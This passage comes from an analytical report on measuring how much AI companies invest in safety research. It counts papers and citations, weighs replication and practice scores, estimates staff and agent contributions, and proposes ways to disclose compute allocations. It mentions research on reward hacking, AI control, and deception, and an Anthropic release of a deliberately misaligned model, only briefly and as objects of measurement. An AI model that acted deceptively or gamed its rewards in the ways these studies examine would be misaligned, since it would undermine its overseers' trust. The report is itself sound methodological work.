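Many of the 67 aren't safety papers. Across both groups, 55% of papers on accuracy were classified as safety research, compared with 26% of papers on medicine and 18% of papers on finance. If the companies' papers follow the same pattern, about 30 of the 67 are safety papers, or roughly 12% of the companies' 255 papers.

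The keyword search behind the 4% was also crude. A medical paper had to mention hospitals, clinicians or health insurance to match, so the search could miss a study of a chatbot's advice to patients, yet it counted papers on reward hacking even if they dealt only with training. The search still supports the broader claim that companies publish little on some obvious dangers. It found only six corporate papers on behavioral risks such as persuasion, and none of them covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Most of the companies' safety research was on alignment and testing, and most of the testing research concerned models before release.

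### What citations reward

The companies look much more important by citations than by papers. These figures from Strauss and colleagues cover all generative AI research, adjusted for authorship:

| | Citations per paper | Citations | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 278 | 17,709 | 64 |
| Meta | 196 | 12,584 | 64 |
| Anthropic | 131 | 8,127 | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 72 | 69,453 | 969 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 11,973 | 369 |
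| Six universities | 22 | 78,858 | 3,578 |

For safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

Citations contain some information, since other researchers rarely ignore an important paper for long. But Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, noted that they reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, which reports this remark, adds that scientists choose what to cite mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work.

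A single paper can account for much of a company's citation total. OpenAI's 2022 paper on using human feedback to train models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit it, containing only an earlier version with no citation count. Including those citations would raise OpenAI's total by 73%, to about 30,700, and its average from 278 to about 480 per paper.

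The same paper shows how citations can reward capabilities work. It describes RLHF, which anyone building a chatbot may want to use, and a citation from a team making a better coding assistant counts as much as one from a team studying deception. Weighting by citations therefore gives the most weight to mixed work, whose classification is most disputed. A measurer could count only citations from other safety papers, or have a language model read each citing sentence and judge what the citing researchers used the work for.

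Citations also take time to accumulate. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) modeled citations year by year and found that most differences in papers' citation patterns only started to appear two years after publication. A paper from March 2025, the last month that Strauss and colleagues covered, had almost no time to collect citations before their study came out that year. A company that expanded its safety research recently will therefore look worse than one that did so in 2021. Comparing papers of the same age removes most of this bias, but the newest research can't be assessed this way until it has had time to collect citations.

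Citation counts also understate the influence of papers in small fields. Few conference papers deal with AI control, so even a landmark paper on it will get few citations. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its topic and year. A control paper with 30 citations, where the average is 10, would score 3, while an RLHF paper with 150 citations, where the average is 100, would score 1.5. But in a topic as small as control, one popular paper can change the average a lot.

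The fame of the institution probably matters too. After accounting for topic, Strauss and colleagues found that the odds of being in the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times as high for corporate papers as for university papers. The companies may do better research, or have better computing resources and models that many people want to read about. Their names may also attract readers to papers that would have gone unnoticed if they had come from a small university. The regression can't separate these explanations.

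Self-citation is easier to correct for. A team that publishes 20 papers a year, each citing five of its earlier ones, gives itself 100 citations a year without anyone else reading its work. An evaluator can exclude citations from papers that share an author or an institution with the cited paper. This will also exclude some legitimate citations, especially in a small field where one company does much of the research.

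It is less clear whether citations favor reliable research. An earlier study of psychology, economics and social science concluded that papers whose results didn't replicate received more citations. Raff reanalyzed the data and found no relationship between replication and citations in those fields, but a positive one in medicine and machine learning. The machine-learning result is encouraging, but Raff chose many of those papers out of personal interest, so they may not be typical.

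Even a public failure to replicate has little effect on a paper's citations. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) covers 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. Citations declined by an average of only 14% in association with the failure's publication.

### Replication and other checks on quality

Independent replication is a more direct test of whether a result is true. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a January 2026 plan for a replication team, proposes rebuilding each experiment from the paper's description rather than just rerunning the original code, and then checking, for example, whether the result holds for other families of models and whether the original comparison was fair. The plan predicts that most papers will replicate with at most a few minor issues and that influential papers will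 rarely be simply wrong. It predicts that a result will more often be true in some sense but narrower than the paper suggests.

Counting only replicated papers would exclude most research in any field. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited medical studies, even though many people had reason to check them. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey of 100 leading journals in which 1% of the published studies were replications. Weighting papers by replication would also favor cheap experiments, since repeating a large training run may cost more than any outside group can afford, and it could reward trivial results that replicate perfectly.

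Safety researchers replicate one another's work, but often don't write a paper about it. In the discussion *Where are the AI safety replications*, one researcher described spending three hours replicating parts of a new paper on the day it came out, then sharing the results on Twitter. A reader of the January 2026 plan suggested that companies surely also replicate techniques privately before adopting them. The plan's author doubted this, but agreed that outsiders can't know. Some published replications aren't independent. For example, Anthropic released an open-source version of a deliberately misaligned model from its own earlier study. Others can now examine the model, but the release itself isn't an outside check.

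Peer review status is easier to look up, but counting only peer-reviewed papers can exclude whole topics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. None of the listed work had gone through formal peer review.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes scoring papers on their research practices instead. Navaie preregistered a study of five markers of good practice, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data so that later changes are visible. The plan calls for a random sample of at least 30 papers from four areas: RLHF, red-teaming and safety evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and robustness. Two people will code each paper. In a pilot, Navaie coded ten papers alone:

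| Marker | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 | 16.8–68.7% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |
| Independent verification | 0 of 10 | 0–27.8% |
| Explicit remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 of 10 | 59.6–98.2% |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 | 1.8–40.4% |

Only the three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness reported worst-case results, and worst-case testing is the subject of research in those areas. The high score for uncertainty means little, because any substantive discussion of limitations was enough to count.

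Even if 10% of all alignment papers had independent verification, a random ten would contain none about 35% of the time, so zero out of ten doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The usual margin-of-error formula, 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), doesn't work here because it gives a margin of zero when the observed rate *r* is zero.

Navaie used the Wilson interval, which includes every true rate *p* that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from *p* itself. For an observed rate of zero, the condition is

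*p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and dividing by *p* gives *p* ≤ 3.84(1 − *p*)/*n*, which rearranges to

*p* ≤ 3.84/(*n* + 3.84).

For ten papers, the limit is 3.84/13.84, or 27.8%. If the true rate were that high, a random sample of ten would contain no verified papers only about 4% of the time. Finding no verified papers in a sample of 30 would lower the limit to 11.3%.

Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The pilot is weaker evidence for this than the interval suggests, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for coding mistakes or an unrepresentative sample. More importantly, the marker counts only verification that the paper itself cites. A new paper can't cite a replication published a year later, so the low score is partly a result of the measure itself.

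Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the results table gives averages of 0.75 for RLHF, 1 for both interpretability and robustness, and zero only for red-teaming. A score of 1 means the researchers checked their own work thoroughly but nobody independent did, so these results are still compatible with very little outside verification. Navaie acknowledges that scores for research practices may not match a paper's quality or its effect on safety.

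### Evidence that a paper made a system safer

People who fund or demand safety research mostly want safer systems, so weighting papers by their use in deployed systems seems ideal. Showing that a paper made a system safer takes several kinds of evidence. The developer has to document that it used the paper's method in a particular model. Someone has to test that model with and without the method, preferably on tests not used in developing it. Recorded failures in real use then have to fall, after allowing for changes in who uses the system and for what. Finally, there should be some reason to think the developer wouldn't have found an equally good method anyway.

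A before-and-after comparison doesn't separate a method's effect from the effects of other changes. Suppose a company adopts a published method for its next model, and harmful answers fall from 50 to 20 per million conversations. If the new model would have given 30 without the method, the method prevented only 10, and other changes prevented the other 20.

Anthropic made the closest attempt at such a measurement in August 2026, when it studied whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. It scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the method closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90% closed 30 of the missing 40 points, or 75%. Anthropic also checked that the model kept its capabilities. For deception, it checked that the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times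 larger and in a separate audit of the model's behavior over several turns of conversation.

A measurer could apply the same score to methods from published papers by testing them all on the same models. This would come much closer to measuring outcomes than counting citations does. But it would work only for papers that propose a fix, and a method that closes most of the gap on a poor benchmark may do little for safety. The experiments also don't cover deployment, where users behave in ways the tests didn't anticipate.

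The companies hold the records that could fill this gap. Strauss and colleagues propose giving accredited researchers tiered access to privacy-protected logs of deployed systems, with legal protection for companies that take part. Researchers could then see whether failures became rarer after a company introduced a new safeguard. Even published descriptions of safeguards in use are rare. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, although these are among the most widely deployed protections.

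Even with better records, weighting papers by their use in deployed systems would be biased. It would favor methods that also help to sell products, and RLHF would probably score highest. Research on dangers that only future systems will pose can't yet have reduced any failures. A paper showing that a popular defense doesn't work may be very valuable because it stops companies from relying on that defense, but there will be no adopted method to trace.

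Nobody seems to have followed a company's safety papers through all of these steps. A measurer could start a more modest project now by taking the safety papers that a company published three years ago and looking for their methods in the system cards of later models, from that company and others. Listing the documented uses beside the paper count would be better than turning them into weights, because a developer may have used a method without disclosing it.

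## Counting the people who do safety research

A count of staff can include researchers whose work stays inside the company, which a count of papers can't do however carefully the papers are weighted. But AI companies rarely publish a list of who works on safety, and many of those people also do other work.

### From names to full-time equivalents

An analyst first lists the organizations in the field, or the teams or job titles if the count covers a single company. The analyst then estimates how many people are in each group and what share of their time they spend on safety research, multiplies the two, and adds up the results. The total is in full-time equivalents (FTE). It needs a date, because a field growing by 20% a year is nearly 10% larger after six months.

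The share of time is usually a guess, so it is better to give a range. Here is an invented company:

| Team | People | Share of time on safety research | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40 | 90–100% | 36–40 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 80–100% | 12–15 |
| Safeguards | 60 | 20–50% | 12–30 |
| Policy | 20 | 0–10% | 0–2 |
| Model training | 100 | 2–10% | 2–10 |
| Total | 235 | | 62–97 |

The count ranges from 55 people, if it includes only the first two teams, to 235, if it includes everyone with any part in safety. About half of the uncertainty in the FTE total comes from the safeguards team, whose members both invent protections and keep them running. Talking once with a member of that team would therefore improve the estimate more than spending a week checking the alignment team's profiles.

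### Where the names come from

Small organizations often list their whole staff on their websites, but large companies seldom do. Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover more people, but people write their own profiles and may not update them for years, and a title like "member of technical staff" doesn't show what someone works on. People named as authors on a company's safety papers certainly did some safety research, but an author list doesn't show how much of their time it took, and it omits everyone who doesn't publish. A company's own statement may rest on real personnel records, but the company chooses who counts as a safety researcher and when to report the number.

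A measurer can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many people are on neither. Suppose the measurer finds 60 safety researchers at a company through profiles and 50 through author lists, with 30 people on both. The profiles include 30 of the 50 authors, or 60%. If they include the same share of all the company's safety researchers, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 names, so 20 people are on neither. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. People who publish on safety probably also mention it in their profiles, so the true total is likely to be above 100.

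Job postings show whom a company wants to hire rather than whom it employs, and they contain less about safety than one might expect. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research of all kinds made up 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's in early March 2026. They also found that OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its listings. That implies roughly 700 openings in total, with about 50 in research and fewer in safety research.

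The result also depends on who selects the postings. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind on its job board, but these include policy and security roles as well as research. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* takes postings directly from the hiring systems of AI safety organizations, which avoids the bias of hand-picking. But it can cover only organizations whose systems are accessible, and it keeps Anthropic separate because most of Anthropic's openings aren't safety work.

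Even the full text of a job posting may not show whether the job is safety research. OpenAI has advertised for a researcher on a team that creates training methods and data to teach AI agents to make better decisions in consequential situations, measures emerging risks, and builds oversight systems. Applicants don't need a background in safety. The job is clearly about preventing harm, but an agent that makes better decisions is also a better product. The work is therefore mixed, and the strict rule would count much of it as capabilities research.

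Job postings are better for following changes over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which shows when a safety role appears and how long it stays open. A posting may disappear because the company filled the role or because it decided not to hire.

### McAleese's estimates for the whole field

The best-known estimates of the size of the field come from Stephen McAleese, who put it at about 400 FTE in 2022 and 1,100 in September 2025:

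| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The technical figure covers work on both misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, including research on interpretability, jailbreaks and robustness. For the 2025 update, McAleese used an AI research tool to find organizations, checked their websites, staff pages, LinkedIn and published work, and made what he described as an intuitive guess for each one. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data gave annual growth of 21% in FTE and 24% in the number of organizations.

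The non-technical figure includes many people outside research organizations, such as 50 at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Organizations that McAleese categorized as "research" account for 161 of the 489 FTE in one version of the non-technical table. That excludes the 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute listed under "governance". The 600 plus perhaps 200 is therefore a better estimate of how many people do safety *research* than the 1,100.

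McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, 22% below the new count of 620. That is respectable for a three-year forecast of a young field. But part of the gap is not due to growth, because the new list includes organizations that were overlooked in the old one. A fair test would count the field in 2025 with the same search and rules as in 2022.

### Checking the table row by row

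McAleese published the estimate for every organization, and several readers checked the work. One noticed that the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. Removing the smaller entry lowers the total from 620 active FTE to 610, while removing the larger one lowers it to 580, which would cut the forecast's error from 136 to 96. The 70 rows in that version of the table also add up to 649 FTE, not the 645 printed at the bottom. Another version of the estimate has 604 active FTE instead of 620.

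People who worked at the listed organizations could correct individual rows. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group listed at 10 FTE, estimated it had 18. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed at 25 in the non-technical table, thought maybe a quarter of its work was relevant, which would be about six FTE. Errors like these partly cancel out in a total of 1,100, but they make the table unreliable for any single organization.

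The more serious objection was that McAleese had counted only people at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The table leaves out, for example, a university researcher who studies robustness full time but calls the subject machine learning. The critic thought that Chinese groups in particular were missing, along with many projects under the name "responsible AI". The table also overcounts, because some staff at safety organizations do other work, but the critic expected the undercounting to be larger. McAleese accepted the main point. The last nine rows of the technical table break its rough order by founding date and look like later additions. They contain 60 FTE, 53 of them in academic groups, one of which is at Peking University. If a single round of additions can raise the total by a tenth, there are probably many more people to find.

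The data also understate growth, because McAleese assigned each organization its present staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in both 2010 and 2025. Someone who was in the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, but the rows for organizations founded by that year add up to 56. The effect is large even over a short period. For 2022, the rows add up to 406 technical FTE, while McAleese's estimate at the time was 300. Growth from 406 to 620 is 15% a year, while growth from 300 to 600 is 26%.

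A better method would record each organization's staff numbers on at least two dates and interpolate between them. This is tedious but not difficult, because web archives keep old staff pages. The method would also leave the current year out of the curve, since the newest organizations won't be on the list yet.

### The Bloomberg count and the gap at OpenAI

McAleese's technical table lists 15 full-time equivalents at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Six months later, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at these three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat describes the method as undisclosed. Mentat also gives figures of roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but it is unclear whether these come from Olson's count. If they do, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between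 them.

Olson's main conclusion doesn't depend on a precise count. If the count were off by 100 people in either direction, the share would still be small, between 2.5% and 4.3% instead of 3.4%. A different denominator could change the share much more. If a fifth of the 11,000 were researchers, for instance, 373 people would be 17% of the research staff.

The gap between 15 and 200 at OpenAI is too large to come from six months of hiring. Most of it probably comes from different definitions. McAleese tried to count teams that work full time on advancing technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size partly from their published research. This would miss people who work on safety some of the time, as McAleese acknowledged, and people who publish nothing. McAleese also listed ten OpenAI staff separately under governance. Olson's column refers to "safety-oriented roles", which could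 cover far more jobs, such as monitoring for abuse, testing products before release, and writing the rules for what a chatbot may answer.

Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes an OpenAI opening for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. That person would surely belong in the 200, but might not be in the 15 if their work led to internal tests rather than papers. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described a narrower group when he complained to Fortune (2024) about the treatment of people "primarily focused on thinking about AGI safety and preparedness". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) A company can have a few such people and a couple of hundred others in safety roles, so both counts can be right.

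The same question arises at Google DeepMind, whose AI safety and alignment department includes one team that works on severe harms from more advanced AI and another that handles safety training for the current Gemini models. A count of staff working on catastrophic risk might include only the first team, while a count of all safety staff would include both. Because counts can differ in this way, the two figures for OpenAI should not appear on one chart as if the company had expanded its safety staff thirteenfold.

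### When a safety team disappears

A count by team also changes when a company reorganizes. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), a Chinese article on turnover in the labs' safety teams, describes repeated reorganizations at OpenAI. The company set up a Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. It created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving the six members into research and product teams. It later put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a former head of alignment, who became vice president for research and safety.

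One reading is that OpenAI was dissolving its safety work. Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, left for Anthropic in 2024 and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety and giving computing power and other resources to product teams. On this view, a researcher who joins a product team takes on that team's deadlines and gradually stops doing safety research, whatever the announcement promised.

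OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave the opposite explanation for the 2026 merger, saying he wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and releases. His argument has some merit, because a separate team may write excellent papers that the people training the next model never read.

A headcount can't distinguish between the two. When the six members of Mission Alignment moved, a count by team name fell by six. Suppose each of them now spends half the week on safety and persuades ten colleagues to spend 5% of theirs on it. That makes 6 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.05 = 6 FTE, the same as before. If they spend all their time on product features instead, the total is zero, but the organization chart would look the same in both cases.

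After a team is dissolved, the useful evidence is what its members do next. A measurer can follow the named members for a year and record whether they still write safety papers, whether their profiles still mention safety, and whether they have left. Leike's complaint is fairly strong evidence about 2024 because Leike ran the team, though people who resign in protest are not neutral witnesses. Chen's statement is weaker because it is evidence only of what management intended. Chan and colleagues suggest using automatic time-tracking software to record how researchers divide their time between activities. This would measure time spent on safety directly if staff accepted it, but it raises privacy concerns.

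A tally of safety researchers kept from press reports will drift downward, because prominent resignations make the news and ordinary hires don't. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI quit publicly, including the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Some people who leave also join a competitor's safety team. Leike's move lowered OpenAI's count and raised Anthropic's, but left the size of the field unchanged.

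### Research without researchers

All these methods miss the research that AI agents do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. In 800 combined hours, using computing that cost about $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap the project was meant to close, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

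If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed more of the gap per hour than the agents did, about 0.29 percentage points compared with 0.12. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. But an hour of agent time cost only $22.50, and nine agents can work 800 hours in under four days. A headcount would include the two people who worked for a week but omit the agents, which produced the larger result.

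Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure how far AI has automated AI research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into over 60 tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI could automate. At level 0, AI plays no part. The middle levels cover assistance and collaboration. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise, and at level 5 it does the task without any human involvement.

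IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic produced its ratings. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings.

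By August 2026, Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. The share led by Claude rose fast, but some of the speed may come from the cut-off for counting work as "led by AI". If AI gradually takes over many kinds of task at about the same time, they will all reach that cut-off within a few months, and the index will jump even though the help researchers get has grown steadily.

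As with sorting papers, people should independently rate a random sample of the work, because Claude is judging work that Claude did, and two copies of a model may make the same mistakes. The weights also matter, because a quarter of task categories, a quarter of working hours and a quarter of the useful results could be very different amounts of research.

The main limitation of the 26% figure for a safety count is that it describes AI R&D as a whole. A company with 50 safety researchers and 950 capabilities researchers has a safety share of 5% by headcount. If agents double the safety researchers' output and quadruple the capabilities researchers' output, the company has the equivalent of 100 people on safety and 3,800 on capabilities. Safety's share of the work is then 2.6%, though its share of headcount is still 5%.

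Automation also makes a falling headcount ambiguous. Chan and colleagues note that a decline in the number of researchers could mean that AI is doing more of the work, but also that fewer people are able to oversee it. They suggest recording researchers' seniority and the spread of their performance, which could be estimated from salaries or computing budgets, for example, because useful AI tools may widen the gap between the most and least productive. A safety team that shrinks from 40 people to 25 may have lost funding, moved people to product teams or handed routine experiments to agents.

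Asking staff how much AI speeds them up is the easiest way to adjust the figures, but the answers are unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its earlier finding that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

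The companies have better evidence, but outsiders see little of it. METR later spent about 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up was due to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR could publish that conclusion, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

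Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations continuing access to its systems so they can monitor measures such as the automation index. The evaluators could ask for the index separately for safety and capabilities teams, along with the number of full-time-equivalent staff on each team. Two ratios would then show whether safety staff were getting as much help from AI as everyone else, and publishing them would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

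## Measuring the compute and money spent on safety research

A headcount leaves out AI agents, but agents need chips to run experiments, so a count of compute includes their work. It can also show when a company employs plenty of safety researchers but won't give them enough compute, which a headcount would miss.

### Strengths and weaknesses of compute

How a company allocates its compute is a good measure of its priorities because compute is usually scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. In it, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use, and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If a company uses a chip for an hour on a safety experiment, it can't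 sell that hour to a customer or use it to train a better model, whereas it gives up almost nothing by saying publicly that safety is important.

The computing equipment in the pool isn't perfectly interchangeable, though. According to the same filing, leased or dedicated equipment may turn out to be a poor fit if the company's needs change. A company gives up less when it gives safety researchers chips that nobody else wanted, even though the number of GPU-hours is the same.

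Compute is also easier to check than most of what a company does. The United Nations (2025) lists several things an inspector could examine, such as operations per second, memory and the connections between machines. It also notes that few companies have the computing power for frontier AI, so a measurer would need records only from those companies.

However, good safety research can be very cheap. Anthropic warns, according to IT之家, that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute doesn't directly represent the effort that goes into safety. The Next Web reports that the project in which nine Claude agents outperformed two human researchers used about $18,000 of compute. A thousand such projects would cost less than 0.05% of the $40 billion a year that Josh You estimates Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure.

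Some safety research, such as training a large model several times to compare methods, is expensive because it uses a lot of compute. Companies whose safety teams work this way therefore score higher on a measure of compute than companies whose teams do theory or small experiments.

A safety team's compute use can also fall because the team has become more efficient. Suppose a team runs 100 experiments in a year at 1,000 GPU-hours each. If it then cuts each experiment to 200 GPU-hours and runs 250 the next year, it does two and a half times as many experiments with half the compute, 50,000 GPU-hours instead of 100,000. Someone who saw only the compute figures might conclude that the company had lost interest in safety.

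Extra compute probably has diminishing returns too. Gan builds this into a model of how a company might divide its chips. In the model, half of what safety researchers learn needs no dedicated compute, since they can learn some things by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute they get. If safety starts with 5% of all compute and its share changes to *s*, researchers learn at

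½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%)

times the original rate. Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only 21%, and quadrupling it to 20% speeds it up by 50%. If nine-tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, a case that Gan also considers, quadrupling the share would add just 10%. These are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real curve. But a company with twice its rival's safety share is probably not making twice the progress.

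### From machine logs to a public breakdown

Dean and Larsen explain how a company could turn its internal records into a public breakdown of its compute. The company would first log every job that runs on its chips, recording the type of chip, the GPU-hours and the time window. For R&D jobs, it would also record the owner, the code and the datasets. For inference jobs, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether the text feeds into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless the job falls under a zero-data-retention arrangement.

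The entries also link jobs to one another. If a safety researcher asks an agent to study deception and the agent starts 200 training runs, the links connect all 200 to the researcher's project. Without those links, the runs might look like ordinary model development.

The proposed log has no separate column for a job's purpose, so someone has to infer it from the rest of the entry. In the sample database on Dean and Larsen's site, one R&D job used 96,000 GPU-hours with a training script and what seems to be a collection of web text, so it is almost certainly capabilities research. Another used 12,400 GPU-hours with an evaluation script and some reinforcement-learning environments. It could be a test for dangerous behavior or a check on whether a new training method improves the model's performance.

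The company next converts hours on different chips into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. This can change the safety share if safety researchers use different chips from everyone else. If a company has 10,000 H100s and 10,000 newer chips, and its safety team uses 1,000 of the H100s, counting chips gives a safety share of 5%. If each newer chip is worth 2.5 H100s, the company has the equivalent of 35,000 H100s and the share is 2.9%. If each is worth four, the share is 2%. The right ratio also depends on the job, because a new chip may be much faster at some calculations and only slightly faster at others. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which readers will need to compare companies.

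AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities research, which includes all mixed work, and non-capabilities research. Reviewers can save a lot of time by starting with the largest jobs. If 500 of 100,000 jobs used 80% of the compute, sorting those 500 by hand would determine most of the capabilities total. This shortcut is less helpful for measuring safety research, because many safety experiments are small and would be among the other 99,500.

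The company also has to estimate how much of its capacity was idle. Dean and Larsen include spare machines kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. Chips that a team has reserved but isn't using are harder to classify. If the safety team reserves 6% of the chips and uses them two-thirds of the time, the company could report 6% for safety, or 4% for safety and 2% idle.

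A chip that is running a job may still do little calculation. Epoch AI notes that research tends to get less calculation out of each chip than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If safety experiments get half as much calculation from each GPU-hour as the rest of R&D, a safety team with 6% of the GPU-hours does only about 3% of the calculation. GPU-hours still seem the better unit for judging a company's priorities, because they measure the chip time the company gave up so that the team could work.

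Finally, the company publishes the breakdown with its method, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects. Dean and Larsen suggest at first including it in the safety framework that companies publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement would create real liability.

The company picks the 30 described projects at random in proportion to their compute, so the fraction that a reader accepts as safety research is an estimate of the fraction of *compute* that went to safety research. Suppose non-capabilities R&D takes 4% of all compute and a reader accepts 24 of the 30 projects. The best estimate is that 80% of this compute, or 3.2% of the company's total, went to safety research. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 90%, or from 2.5% to 3.6% of the total. Publishing a report every two weeks for a year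 would narrow this range considerably, although long projects would appear more than once.

An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think that, with additional measures, auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to mislead. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is acceptable for a capabilities share of 64% but larger than a safety share of 4%.

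### Working through the example disclosure

Dean and Larsen's invented company has two disclosures, one from before it slows down its capabilities research and one from after:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
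| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 2% needs its own row because the other figures in the first column add up to only 98%. Dean and Larsen add it to the 64% to get their figure of 66% for the company's capabilities compute.

The first column is the breakdown from the opening section. Safety's share is 4% of all compute, or 8% if the safeguard classifiers count, and 5.9% of R&D compute. Other choices change these shares less. Counting the customer traffic as R&D lowers the 5.9% to 5.7%, and leaving idle chips out of the total raises the 4% to 4.3%.

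After the slowdown, non-capabilities R&D takes 11% of all compute, nearly three times its earlier share of 4%. Its share of R&D compute rises more than sixfold, to 11/30, or 37%. Much of that increase comes from the cut in capabilities research. If the company had made the same cut and left non-capabilities R&D at 4% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would still have risen to 4/23, or 17%. To find out whether safety researchers got more chips, we should look at their share of all compute and at the size of the total.

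Calling non-capabilities R&D "safety research" is also a simplification, because the category includes any R&D that does little for capabilities. Westover and Sheffield, for instance, count "narrow product development" as non-capabilities R&D, along with narrow safety work. The 4% could therefore be too high an estimate of safety research, but it could also be too low because it leaves out all mixed work.

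The source of extra safety compute also matters. In Gan's model, a company starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. If it moves ten percentage points from customers to safety, capabilities research continues at the same pace. If it takes them from capabilities research instead, a period of rapid progress that would have taken 18 months takes about 1.3 months longer. Safety gets 15% of all compute either way, so only a full breakdown of the company's compute would show the difference.

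### Anthropic's snapshot of one week

Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute from July 13 to 20, 2026. This seems to be the closest any leading company has come to disclosing how much compute it uses for safety research. Anthropic counted mixed work as capabilities research and left out the compute for its safeguard classifiers. According to IT之家, it calls the estimate conservative for these reasons.

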